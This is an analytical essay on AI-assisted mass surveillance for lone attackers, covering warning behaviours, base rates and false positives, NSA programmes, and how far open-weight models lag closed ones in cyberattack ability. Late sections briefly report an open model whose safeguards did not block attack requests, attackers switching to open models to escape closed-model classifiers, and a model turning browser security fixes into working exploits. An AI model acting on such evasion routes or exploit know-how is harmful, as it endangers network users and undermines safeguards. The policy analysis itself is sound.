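The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020, each of which injured or killed at least three people. Three-quarters of the attackers had worried others beforehand. Half were acting on a grievance, such as a feud with a neighbour or a dispute at work. Many had made threats, but few of those who threatened their eventual target said where or when they would attack. A rule that requires such details before anyone acts would therefore miss most of these attackers, which supports OpenAI's decision to drop that requirement for referring users to the police.

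### What people knew about lone terrorists

*Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (2022) cites research suggesting that mass murderers and lone-actor terrorists may have similar origins, so studying one group can help us understand the other. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 people who carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone in the United States and Europe. Other people knew about the person's extremist beliefs in 79 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58 per cent someone else knew details of the preparations.

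A 2019 FBI study gives a much lower figure for how often other people knew about an attacker's preparations. It covers 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*. HSToday reports that someone else knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of the cases, and that 33 of the attacks were fatal, killing 258 people in total.

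The two studies used different sources and definitions, but part of the gap may come from whom they included. Gill, Horgan and Deckert also included people whose plots failed, while the FBI counted only attacks that went ahead. A plot is more likely to fail if someone knows about it and tells the police. If that explains the difference, the lower figure better describes the attackers who are not stopped today, whom mass surveillance would have to find.

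WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) says that 83 per cent of the attackers in the FBI's study had earlier been hostile or aggressive and that 96 per cent had produced writing or videos for other people to see. But John Wyman, who led the FBI centre that did the research, told reporters that there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat, according to UPI (2019). Being male was the only characteristic that all the attackers shared.

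### Signs of intent and signs of preparation

Threat assessors are the police officers, psychologists and others who judge whether a worrying person may become violent. Many of them look for eight warning behaviours, which the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues described in 2011:

- Pathway behaviour: researching, planning or preparing for an attack, or starting to carry it out.
- Fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the individual's work or relationships.
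- Identification: seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause, or modelling oneself on earlier attackers.
- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, that tests whether the person is able to do such a thing.
- Energy burst: a sudden increase in activity related to the target.
- Leakage: telling a third party about the intention to do harm.
- Last resort: signs of desperation, as though violence were the only option left.
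- Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or to the police.

Most of these signs are mainly evidence of intent, while pathway behaviour also shows preparation. Evidence of only one kind is easy to misread. A man who says he would like to kill his manager may just be angry, and a man who buys a rifle may be going hunting. A man who does both in one week is much more worrying. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, an analysis of British lone actors, found that the vast majority had a grievance, became more determined to act, acquired the ability to do so and planned an attack.

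Fixation is hard to distinguish from ordinary interest. About a fifth of the attackers in the Secret Service's study had an excessive or worrying interest in violence, such as repeatedly watching footage of beheadings. Seven had researched earlier mass attacks, which journalists and students also do.

Preparation for a shooting often leaves little to detect. In the FBI's 2018 study, 35 per cent of the shooters already owned a gun and 40 per cent bought one legally for the attack. Silver and colleagues could determine how long the planning took in 34 cases, and in 26 of them it took at least a week. But more than half of the shooters whose preparation time was known obtained what they needed within a week. Only 14 per cent approached or watched the target beforehand and 10 per cent researched the site, probably because nearly three-quarters had some connection to the place they attacked and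 could learn its layout through ordinary activities such as going to work.

Some of the last signs are practical. Eighteen of the attackers in the Secret Service's study did things such as giving away their possessions, cancelling a cable subscription or transferring a house to a relative. A bank or cable company might have a record of this, but someone moving abroad would leave the same record.

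### What friends hear and what software can read

Friends and relatives learn about most warning signs in person. In the shootings that Silver and colleagues studied, other people noticed something worrying in what the shooter said in 95 per cent of cases, in what the shooter physically did in 86 per cent, in written messages in 27 per cent, and in online behaviour in 16 per cent.

The last figure covers 2000 to 2013 and is probably too low for today, because people now spend much more of their lives online. In its study of attacks from 2016 to 2020, the Secret Service found worrying online communications by nearly a quarter of the attackers. The two studies counted different things, so the difference does not prove an increase. Even in the later study, investigators found no such messages from most attackers.

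A program that scans public posts would therefore miss much of what relatives hear at home. Microphones in every home, or Bostrom's wearable tags, might pick it up, but they would also record everyone else's private conversations. Making it easier for relatives who have heard a warning to ask for help would be far less intrusive, though it would not find attackers who tell nobody.

The timing of online messages matters as well. In October 2018 Robert Bowers killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh after posting for months on the social network Gab. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, published in 2026, examined those posts for warning behaviours. The only post that counted as leakage appeared about a minute before he attacked. He had posted less often during the week before the attack, and not at all the day before.

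Even a perfect program reading Gab in real time could have given the police only about a minute's notice from that post. It might have detected his silence earlier, but people stop posting for a day for many harmless reasons. His case also shows that the FBI's figure of 96 per cent for writing and videos is less encouraging than it looks, because a manifesto can explain the motive fully and still appear too late to help anyone.

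### The same signs in ordinary people

Most of this research looks back at the lives of attackers, so it can show that a sign is common among them but not that it distinguishes them from other people. Silver and colleagues call their own work "purely descriptive" for this reason. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an argument with a manager seems much more significant after a shooting.

In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how common the warning signs are among people who have not attacked anyone. They surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in the United Kingdom, the United States and western Europe, and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. They put the most sensitive questions directly to a third of the sample.

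Of these 706 people, 19.6 per cent had looked at propaganda from an extremist group, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others and 10.9 per cent had interacted with extremists online. In the full sample, 22.6 per cent knew of someone else with an extremist ideology. So although most lone terrorists had let others know about their extremist views, a relative's report that someone holds such views is weak evidence by itself that the person will attack.

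The researchers also counted how many signs the average person in each group had:

| Kind of sign | Ordinary people | Lone-actor terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Recent stresses, such as money problems or a death in the family | 5.30 | 3.23 |
| Less sensitive facts about background and character, such as unemployment | 5.63 | 5.66 |
| Contact with extremists or their material | 0.72 | 2.66 |

Ordinary people reported more stress than was recorded for the terrorists, partly because they described their own lives, while the information about the terrorists came from sources such as court records and news reports. A journalist is unlikely to report minor stresses, such as a friend breaking a promise to a bomber. The comparison still shows that stress cannot identify an attacker. Contact with extremism separates the groups better, although many ordinary people had some contact too.

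The survey's participants also came from a paid online panel and were not a representative sample. Some may have lied about sensitive matters, so the researchers tested an indirect method. They gave one group a list of five harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and asked everyone only how many applied to them. The difference between the two groups' averages should equal the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. But one estimate was that minus 40 per cent of people had interacted with extremists online, which is impossible, so the researchers relied on the direct answers.

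The value of a warning sign depends on how much more common it is among attackers than among everyone else. In a rough comparison, 56 per cent of shooters leaked violent intent, while 12.8 per cent of ordinary people had expressed a desire to hurt others. If these figures measured the same behaviour, it would be about 4.4 times as common among shooters. If one adult in a million were planning a mass attack, the rate among adults who had expressed such a desire would still be only about four in a million.

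Mental illness is an even less useful warning sign. Silver and colleagues could confirm a diagnosis for 25 per cent of the shooters, while 26.2 per cent of the people surveyed reported a mental disorder. The true figure for the shooters may be higher, because Silver and colleagues had no information either way for another 37 per cent. Clemmow and colleagues did find more diagnosed disorders among lone terrorists than among ordinary people. But *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a review of many studies, concluded that even the rates for lone actors are broadly what one would expect in the general population.

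Watching only people with extreme views would still leave the problem of working out which of them will attack. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) notes that radicalised people do not necessarily become terrorists. Leiden University reported in March 2025 that radicalised people are more likely than the general population to have a history of violent crime or to have told someone that they want to harm others. These signs may help to identify radicalised people without showing which of them will attack.

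A better test compares extremists who turned to terrorism with extremists who did not. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Does Radicalization Usually Not Lead to Terrorist Violence?* describes a three-year project that made this comparison using 159 variables. Researchers can still start such a comparison after the outcome is known, but it is at least designed to identify what separates attackers from the people most easily mistaken for them.

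### Professional threat assessment

A threat assessment usually begins when somebody reports a concern about a person. The assessors gather information from people around that person, judge whether violence is likely and try to make it less so. They might arrange mental health treatment, help settle a dispute or, if there are grounds, involve the police. The Secret Service says these programmes do not aim to predict who will become violent. It has found no profile of an attacker and warns that most people who show these signs never attack anyone.

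Assessors can use the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a history of criminal violence. It relies on structured professional judgement, in which assessors consider every item on a list but decide for themselves how much each one matters in the case. An actuarial tool instead uses a fixed formula to turn the answers into a score.

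Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of TRAP-18 and five other tools. Across the TRAP-18 studies they could combine, the average correlation between the tool's results and actual violence was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is strong for a tool of this kind, but results varied widely between studies.

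All of these studies also assessed people after it was known who had become violent, so nobody has shown that TRAP-18 can predict an attack. Many of the studies had very small samples and relied on public information such as news reports. The review covered only studies published before 2022.

Trained researchers usually agreed with each other when they used these tools, with kappa scores from 0.76 to 0.93, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of the two studies of real casework, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, so two professionals might reach different conclusions about the same person. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful checklists, but they say nobody should base an important security decision on a tool alone.

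Assessors use TRAP-18 on people who have already attracted concern, because it requires detailed knowledge of a person's life. To recognise a fixation, an assessor has to know what someone was like before and whether he is now losing his job or his friends because of the obsession. Software that scans millions of accounts would have only fragments of that information. It might find a man who posts every day about a politician, but he could be a campaigner, a reporter or a stalker.

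The original report also narrows the search. In the earlier example, expressing a desire to hurt others raised the chance that someone was planning an attack from one in a million to four in a million. If one in 500 of the people reported to assessors were planning violence, a sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about one in 125. The sign would probably be weaker in practice, because many people are reported for saying such things. Even so, an assessor with a few hundred reports has a much easier task than a program searching a whole country.

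AI might help within that smaller group. Clemmow and colleagues think actuarial methods may be most useful for deciding which cases to examine first when there are many reports and few staff. Software could do that sorting without monitoring people who hadn't been reported, provided that a person still occasionally read the cases it ranked lowest.

### How AI may change the signs

The attackers in the FBI and Secret Service studies all acted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the studies cannot show whether chatbots have made warning signs more or less common. There is little systematic evidence on this question yet.

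AI could remove some warning signs by replacing the people an attacker would otherwise ask for help. *Scattered Attacks* describes a recurring finding that most lone terrorists are "not that alone", since many have personal ties to radical networks or once took part in radical movements. Someone who needed technical advice might once have asked a contact in such a network, who could have been an informer. If a model can answer the question instead, the police lose a chance to learn of the plot.

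This would not affect leakage to relatives and friends, most of whom are not accomplices, unless attackers confided in a chatbot instead. The warning would then reach a company whose staff have never met the person, and a sister or classmate who could have judged whether he was serious might never hear it.

A conversation with a chatbot can leave a far more detailed record than one with a friend. Silver and colleagues found evidence of planning in journals and on computer hard drives that other people probably could not have known about until after the attack. A long exchange with a commercial model may resemble such a journal, but the provider can read it while there is still time to act. The exchange might also show both intent and preparation, if a user describes whom he hates and then asks for practical help.

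A record is useful only if someone recognises the danger and acts on it, which OpenAI failed to do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the attacker uses an open-weight model on his own computer, the record stays there and the police may find it only after the attack. AI could also speed up planning. If a plan takes a week instead of a month, relatives have about a quarter of the time to notice that something is wrong.

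### What may not apply to a biological attack

Too few people have attempted a biological attack alone for anyone to calculate how often such attackers leak their intent. Three cases would be far too few to show that leakage is usual, even if all three attackers had told someone. If only 37 per cent of such attackers leaked their intent, all three attackers in a sample of three would still have done so about one time in 20.

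Someone who wants to start an epidemic may behave differently from a shooter. In the FBI's study, 64 per cent of the shooters intended to attack a particular person or group, and many had threatened or confronted their targets beforehand. Someone who wants to infect strangers may have no particular victim to threaten. He may also have more reason to keep quiet, because the work would probably take much longer than buying a gun, and a single report could end it.

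A biological attack would take longer to prepare than a shooting and would leave more to find, but relatives might not understand what they saw. A mother who hears her son talk about shooting his classmates knows what he means, but she might think laboratory equipment in the garage was for a hobby. A supplier or an experienced biologist would be more likely to recognise that something was wrong.

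Even experts could miss an attacker who already works in a laboratory. Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the anthrax letters in 2001, handled anthrax as part of his job. The work of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases could also have had a legitimate purpose. For people like them, checks on access to dangerous organisms and on unusual experiments are more likely to reveal an attack than a search of everyone's messages. Such checks would not cover a self-taught attacker working at home, whose orders or questions to an AI model might be the only warning signs.

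## What happens when a detector is run on a whole population

To find an attacker whom nobody reports, a government would have to search among people it has no reason to suspect. Nearly all of them would be innocent. With such a low base rate (the share of attackers in the population), even a very accurate detector would flag far more innocent people than attackers.

### Three hundred attackers among 300 million people

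Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 future attackers, or one in a million. Bostrom thinks the true share of people whom nothing would deter is plausibly higher. A detector examines everyone's messages and records once. It catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else (false positives).

The detector would flag 270 attackers and about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 innocent people for each attacker. It is still an excellent detector, because someone it flags is about 900 times as likely to be an attacker as someone picked at random from the population. By a rough estimate, someone who expresses a desire to hurt others is only about four times as likely.

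Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) imagine a test that detects 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. If one American in a thousand had the disease, testing everyone would find 297,000 patients and send nearly 3 million healthy people for unnecessary biopsies. The attackers in the example are a thousand times rarer than these patients.

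Bostrom's frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. At that ratio, a detector that caught 270 attackers could flag at most 27,000 innocent people. If *f* is the false-positive rate, *b* the base rate and *d* the share of attackers detected, the number of innocent people flagged per attacker caught is roughly *f*/(*b* × *d*). Setting this to 100 gives *f* = 100 × 0.000001 × 0.9, or 0.009 per cent. The detector in the example flags about 11 times too many innocent people to meet even this harsh standard. If the country had only 30 attackers, the detector would flag about 110 times too many.

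### A second review

AI could make it affordable to check everyone whom the first detector flags. Detectives who spent 40 hours on each of 300,000 people would need 12 million hours, a year's work for about 6,000 detectives. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 each time an AI agent tried to identify someone online. Judging a person's intentions might take a better model and much more reading, but even at $400 each, the reviews would cost only $120 million.

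Suppose this second review also catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocents. About 3,000 innocents and 243 attackers would still be flagged, or about 12 innocents for each attacker. That is well below Bostrom's figure of a hundred, so a frightened government might find mass detention much easier to defend.

The figure of 3,000 is correct only if the two stages make independent errors, so that an innocent person wrongly flagged by the first detector is no more likely than any other innocent person to be wrongly flagged by the second. But suppose 60,000 of the flagged innocents resemble attackers in their messages and records, perhaps because they write crime novels, study extremists or fantasise about violence they will never commit. A second model that uses the same material will probably flag them again. If it flags all of them and clears 99 per cent of the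 other 240,000, 62,400 innocents remain, or about 257 for each attacker. A third review would clear nearly all of the remaining 2,400 but none of the 60,000, and it would miss another 24 attackers.

A government that had tested each stage separately on ordinary people might therefore believe it was jailing 3,000 innocent people when it was jailing more than 60,000. Shared errors do have one benefit, which is that if both stages detect the same careless attackers, the second will miss fewer than 27 of the 270.

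New evidence about a flagged person is more useful than a new model. An officer in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could question the wearer, and a novelist flagged by mistake could explain herself in a minute. But an officer who only reads the software's reasons may repeat its mistake. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a frontier model can combine a social media post, a location and a pattern of payments into a written case against someone that a reviewing officer might find persuasive. Older policing software produced only maps of risk, so a fluent explanation could make human review less independent than it was before.

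### What the missed attackers could do

The first stage misses 30 of the 300 attackers, and adding the second raises that to 57. Against shootings, the detector could still save many lives. If each attacker would have killed five people, and police stopped everyone the first stage flagged, they would save 1,350 of 1,500 lives.

If a single success would be catastrophic and every attacker were certain to succeed, stopping 270 of the 300 would give no protection. Even if each attacker had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 95 per cent without screening and 26 per cent after the first stage. Adding the second review would spare almost all the innocent people but raise the chance of catastrophe to 44 per cent.

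The government could instead make the first detector more sensitive. If it caught 99 per cent of attackers but flagged 1 per cent of innocent people, it would miss only three attackers, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 3 per cent. It would also flag 3 million innocent people, about 10,000 for each attacker. A government would therefore have to accept the most false accusations when dealing with the threats that best justify watching everyone.

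### Screening people repeatedly

One screening is not enough, because a search in January cannot detect a plan that someone forms in June. Many shooters obtain what they need within a week, so even monthly screening would often be too slow.

If the detector's errors were independent from one screening to the next, 12 monthly screenings would catch almost every attacker who was preparing throughout the year. They would also flag about 3.6 million innocent people at least once, and daily screening would flag about 92 million. At the other extreme, if the detector made the same errors every time, it would flag the same 300,000 innocent people and miss the same 30 attackers, however often it ran.

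A real system would fall between these extremes. Officials could keep a list of people they had cleared, so that they did not investigate the novelist every month. But the list would also protect an attacker who had passed one investigation, unless officials reopened cases when new information appeared.

Attackers may also hide their plans. If half of them did so well enough that the detector found only 10 per cent of that half, it would catch 150 attackers instead of 270 and still flag 300,000 innocent people. Running it again would find few more of the careful attackers, who may also be the most capable.

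Jonas and Harper note that terrorists could defeat a search for unusual behaviour by acting as normally as possible. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 did not have to pretend much. They had bank accounts and driving licences, and one was listed under his own name in the San Diego phone book. These records would have been very useful to an investigator who already knew the names, but they contained little that a detector could use to distinguish the men from millions of others.

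### Too few attacks to learn from

Jonas, then a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, support analysing data by starting with a suspect and following that person's links to others. They reject what they call predictive data mining, which searches everyone's data for a pattern that predicts terrorism.

Jonas and Harper argue that a program needs many past examples to learn a pattern. Banks can teach software to detect credit card fraud because they have many thousands of known cases a year. When they wrote, major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each involved different planning. Shops have far more data about their customers, yet more than 90 per cent of the people they target with advertising typically do not respond. A wasted letter costs the shop perhaps a dollar, but the same error rate in a terrorism investigation would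 violate innocent people's rights and waste years of work.

They also describe a search that Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, ran shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His criteria included ethnicity and religion. The software first produced 32,000 names, which he eventually narrowed to the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were among the 19 hijackers. The list would have been a remarkable lead before the attacks, but Asher made it when the hijackers and their methods were already known. Even then, it missed 14 of the hijackers and included about 240 other people for each one it found.

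Language models weaken the argument that there are too few past attacks to train a detector. They learn what threats and plans mean from ordinary text, so they do not need thousands of examples of attacks. A model can recognise that a message about killing a concert audience is alarming even if nobody has attacked a concert in that way. This makes language models better than the software Jonas and Harper criticised at detecting attackers who put their intentions into words.

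Attacks are so rare that it is still hard to know how well a model works. Researchers could measure its false-positive rate by running it on a million ordinary people, since even a rate of 0.009 per cent would produce about 90 flags. They can measure its detection rate only on actual attackers. If it flagged nine of ten past attackers in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The test might also overstate the detection rate, because the model's training data may have included news reports about those attackers.

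Interpreting messages better does not change the base rate either. A model that reads everyone's messages still has to flag fewer than one in 11,000 innocent people to reach Bostrom's ratio. It also cannot interpret a plan that nobody writes down or says aloud.

Taipale (2007) replied to the Cato paper before a US Senate committee, defending the need for predictive tools in counterterrorism. He proposed controls such as tamper-proof audits to keep the tools under familiar kinds of oversight. An audit could show who had misused a system, but it would not reduce the number of innocent people the system flagged.

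### What the telephone records achieved

The US National Security Agency (NSA) once collected records of most Americans' telephone calls under a programme that became public in 2013. The records showed which numbers had been in contact but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined classified files to find out what the collection had achieved.

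The intelligence agencies had put together a list of 54 successes, 12 of which involved these records. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) sorts the 12 by what the records contributed, with some cases in more than one group:

| Contribution of the records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
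| Helped investigators to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to stop an attack | 0 |

The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whose number was indirectly linked to a Somali number that the NSA was tracking. He had sent money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him again without the NSA's help.

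Targeted monitoring uncovered the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, and bulk telephone records added almost nothing to the investigation. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted urgent emails from an unknown man in the United States asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi and followed him. The bulk records later gave the FBI an unknown number belonging to one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

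More than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office alone worked on Zazi's case. If just one in 1,000 of the 300,000 people flagged in the example received the same attention, the FBI would need 30,000 agents for them.

Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 9/11 hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. PCLOB replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, but did not tell the FBI.

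These findings are strong evidence that the telephone programme was of little use, since PCLOB examined successes that the government itself had chosen. They are weaker evidence about AI screening, because NSA analysts started with a suspicious number and followed its contacts for up to three steps, rather than running a detector on everyone. The records they used also contained no conversations. An AI system that read conversations might find plots that call records could not reveal, though the low base rate would still be a problem.

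### What targeted collection achieved

Zazi's emails came from a targeted search, and targeted searches have a better record overall. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of particular foreigners abroad. The Washington Times (2014) reported that PCLOB had reviewed about 20 cases in which this material supported an existing investigation and about 30 in which it prompted a new one, and that well over 100 arrests followed.

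PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives more recent examples. Section 702 material helped foreign police arrest people planning an attack on a concert in Europe. In 2023 it also helped the FBI stop a possibly imminent attack on infrastructure in the United States, less than a month after the FBI first identified the suspect.

Although the programme is targeted, it had about 350,000 targets in a year. The 2026 report does not give the number of plots discovered per target, and its examples come largely from the agencies that use the programme. It says that 63 per cent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 material reported by the NSA, but this measures how much officials use the material, not how many attacks it prevents. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, according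 to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), but it had only one when its staff issued the report.

In 2023, PCLOB was more critical of searching the programme's collected messages for information about Americans. Extracts published by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, show that the FBI had struggled to give examples of the unique value of this practice in criminal investigations. The FBI has since cut these searches by 87 per cent, to 7,413 in 2025. PCLOB's staff welcomed better compliance with the rules but worried that agents might now avoid searches that could reveal a threat.

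Targeting may not fully explain why the two programmes had different results, because Section 702 also covers the content of messages, which the telephone programme did not. But starting with a suspect does give analysts a much higher base rate, so an urgent question about explosives is stronger evidence of a threat when someone sends it to an al-Qaeda courier than when a student types it into a search engine.

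### Measuring police software

Police have already tried to predict crime with software, though usually for places rather than people. Such predictions are hard to evaluate because they affect the data. If officers patrol a district more, they record more crime there, and the software then gives it a higher risk score. The Mondaq commentary describes this feedback loop, which can make a forecast look accurate even if crime is no more common in that district than elsewhere. A fair test would compare the chosen districts with similar ones that received the same number of patrols.

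Researchers have measured errors more directly in face recognition. The commentary cites a 2019 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that software misidentified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as those of white men. The best programs have since narrowed the gap, but many police forces do not have them. These tests measure whether software can match a face, not whether it can judge if someone intends to kill.

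Unequal error rates would matter a great deal in mass screening. Suppose the detector's overall false-positive rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the rate for one-tenth of the population is ten times the rate for everyone else. That tenth would account for more than half of the 300,000 innocent people flagged. Being flagged could also do severe harm. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent six months in jail after software matched her to a fraud suspect 1,200 miles away.

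### When screening adds to reports

Suppose the public reports 120 of the 300 attackers, about the same share as in the FBI's study of shooters, along with about 60,000 innocent people. Suppose also that police always recognise an attacker when they investigate one. If they can investigate 60,000 people a year and choose only from those reported, they will find nearly all of the 120.

Mass screening would flag another 162 attackers whom nobody had reported, along with about 300,000 innocent people. If the police gave these flags the same priority as reports, they could investigate only one case in six. They would find about 20 attackers from the reports and 27 from the flags, or 47 in all, which is less than half the number they would have stopped without screening. Jonas and Harper warn that false leads take investigators away from genuine ones.

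Police could avoid that loss by investigating reports first and using the detector to sort them. The detector would probably make more mistakes among reported people, because they resemble attackers more than most people do. Even if it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, it would flag 108 attackers and about 6,000 innocent people. That is about 55 innocent people for each attacker, one-twentieth of the ratio for the whole population.

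Screening everyone would then help only if the police had investigators to spare, and they would have to investigate about 1,850 more people to find each additional attacker. A second review could greatly reduce that number if it drew on new evidence. For shootings, the extra work might be worthwhile if the checks were quick and did little harm to innocent people. But even with enough staff to investigate every report and flag, the police would miss 18 attackers whom neither the public nor the detector had noticed. That would be far too many if any one of them could start a catastrophic pandemic.

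## Whether attack capability spreads while surveillance capability concentrates

Only a government or a very large company could run a detector on 300 million people. Help with an attack may be much easier to get, because anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it. According to the asymmetry argument, almost anyone will be able to get AI's help with an attack, while only states and a few companies will be able to monitor a society. If that is right, people will face more danger from strangers and will also depend more on governments they cannot watch in return.

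### What an attack needs and what surveillance needs

An attacker needs knowledge, materials and persistence. A government that wants to monitor a society needs access to data, computing power, the authority to compel people, and officers or machines to act on what the software finds. AI supplies knowledge, which costs almost nothing to copy. It can also analyse data, but it doesn't give anyone a right to the data or a police force.

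Mass surveillance also takes far more tokens than a cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports tests in which each model could use up to 100 million tokens on one attempt to break into a simulated company network. That cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Analysing footage from every American camera for a year would take about 315 quadrillion tokens on Dwarkesh's assumptions, roughly 3 billion times the limit for one attempt.

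Computing will become more affordable for everyone, but this will not give private citizens any legal authority. Dwarkesh describes AI as giving people more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and a government starts with a monopoly on violence. He would like citizens to be able to use AI to check the government as effectively as it can use AI to monitor them, but doubts this will happen. For example, a woman who films every police car on her street can publish the footage but cannot search the police station or arrest an officer.

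### Why the weak can destroy but rarely rule

Amodei worries mainly about small actors when he writes about destruction, and about large ones when he writes about seizing power. He argues that anyone seizing power must be strong enough to overcome everyone else, so the danger comes from the most powerful actors and those closest to AI. Someone who wants to destroy has to overcome only the defence. If defending is much harder than attacking, even a weak attacker can succeed, and there are far more weak actors than strong ones.

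Mass surveillance favours the strong because data becomes more useful when it is combined. If a database of car journeys covers two cities, the police can follow a car from one to the other. A hundred thousand householders with one camera each cannot monitor a country unless somebody combines their footage, as Flock does with vehicle scans. Attackers do not need to combine anything, because one successful attack with a contagious pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

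The argument about destruction holds only where defence is hard, so it would be much weaker for airborne pathogens if clean indoor air became common.

Amodei also ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, other non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies last. A government that hosts large data centres could seize them and run advanced AI there, even if it could not develop the best models itself. AI companies have the computing power and the users but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The ranking is one man's judgement, and he admits it is awkward that he runs a company in the group he ranks last.

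He expects the leader's advantage to grow if each generation of AI helps to build the next. He adds that even if several powers remained evenly matched, each could repress its own population, because ordinary people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves.

### How far open models lag

Whether attack capability spreads depends on how quickly attackers can get capable models that no company monitors. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch combined the results of many tests into one score and, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to score higher. The average from January 2023 to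 October 2025 had been three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up in general ability.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Companies that make closed models also withhold some of their best ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would really be nearly eight months. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside services that run the open models may make them perform worse.

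AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in computer attacks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, but its tests differ from AISI's, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

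A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks only about a third to a little over half as long.

People draw very different conclusions from the same models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is too late to keep powerful attack abilities away from malicious users, and interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries as a sign that they accept this. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Both can be right, because an open model can be far behind the best closed models and still be good enough to attack a badly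 protected network.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model. The model was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block the requests.

### What the delay is good for

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw in January and an open model can do it in June. The closed model's classifiers can keep attackers from using that ability until June, but after that they stop only attackers who don't switch to the open model. By then the closed model will have newer abilities, and its classifiers will restrict the use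 of those for a few months.

A developer that releases a model openly cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. It may take longer before people can run the largest models privately, because these need expensive hardware. However, Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year.

Whether a few months are enough depends on the defence. Software developers can find and repair many flaws in that time, but attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

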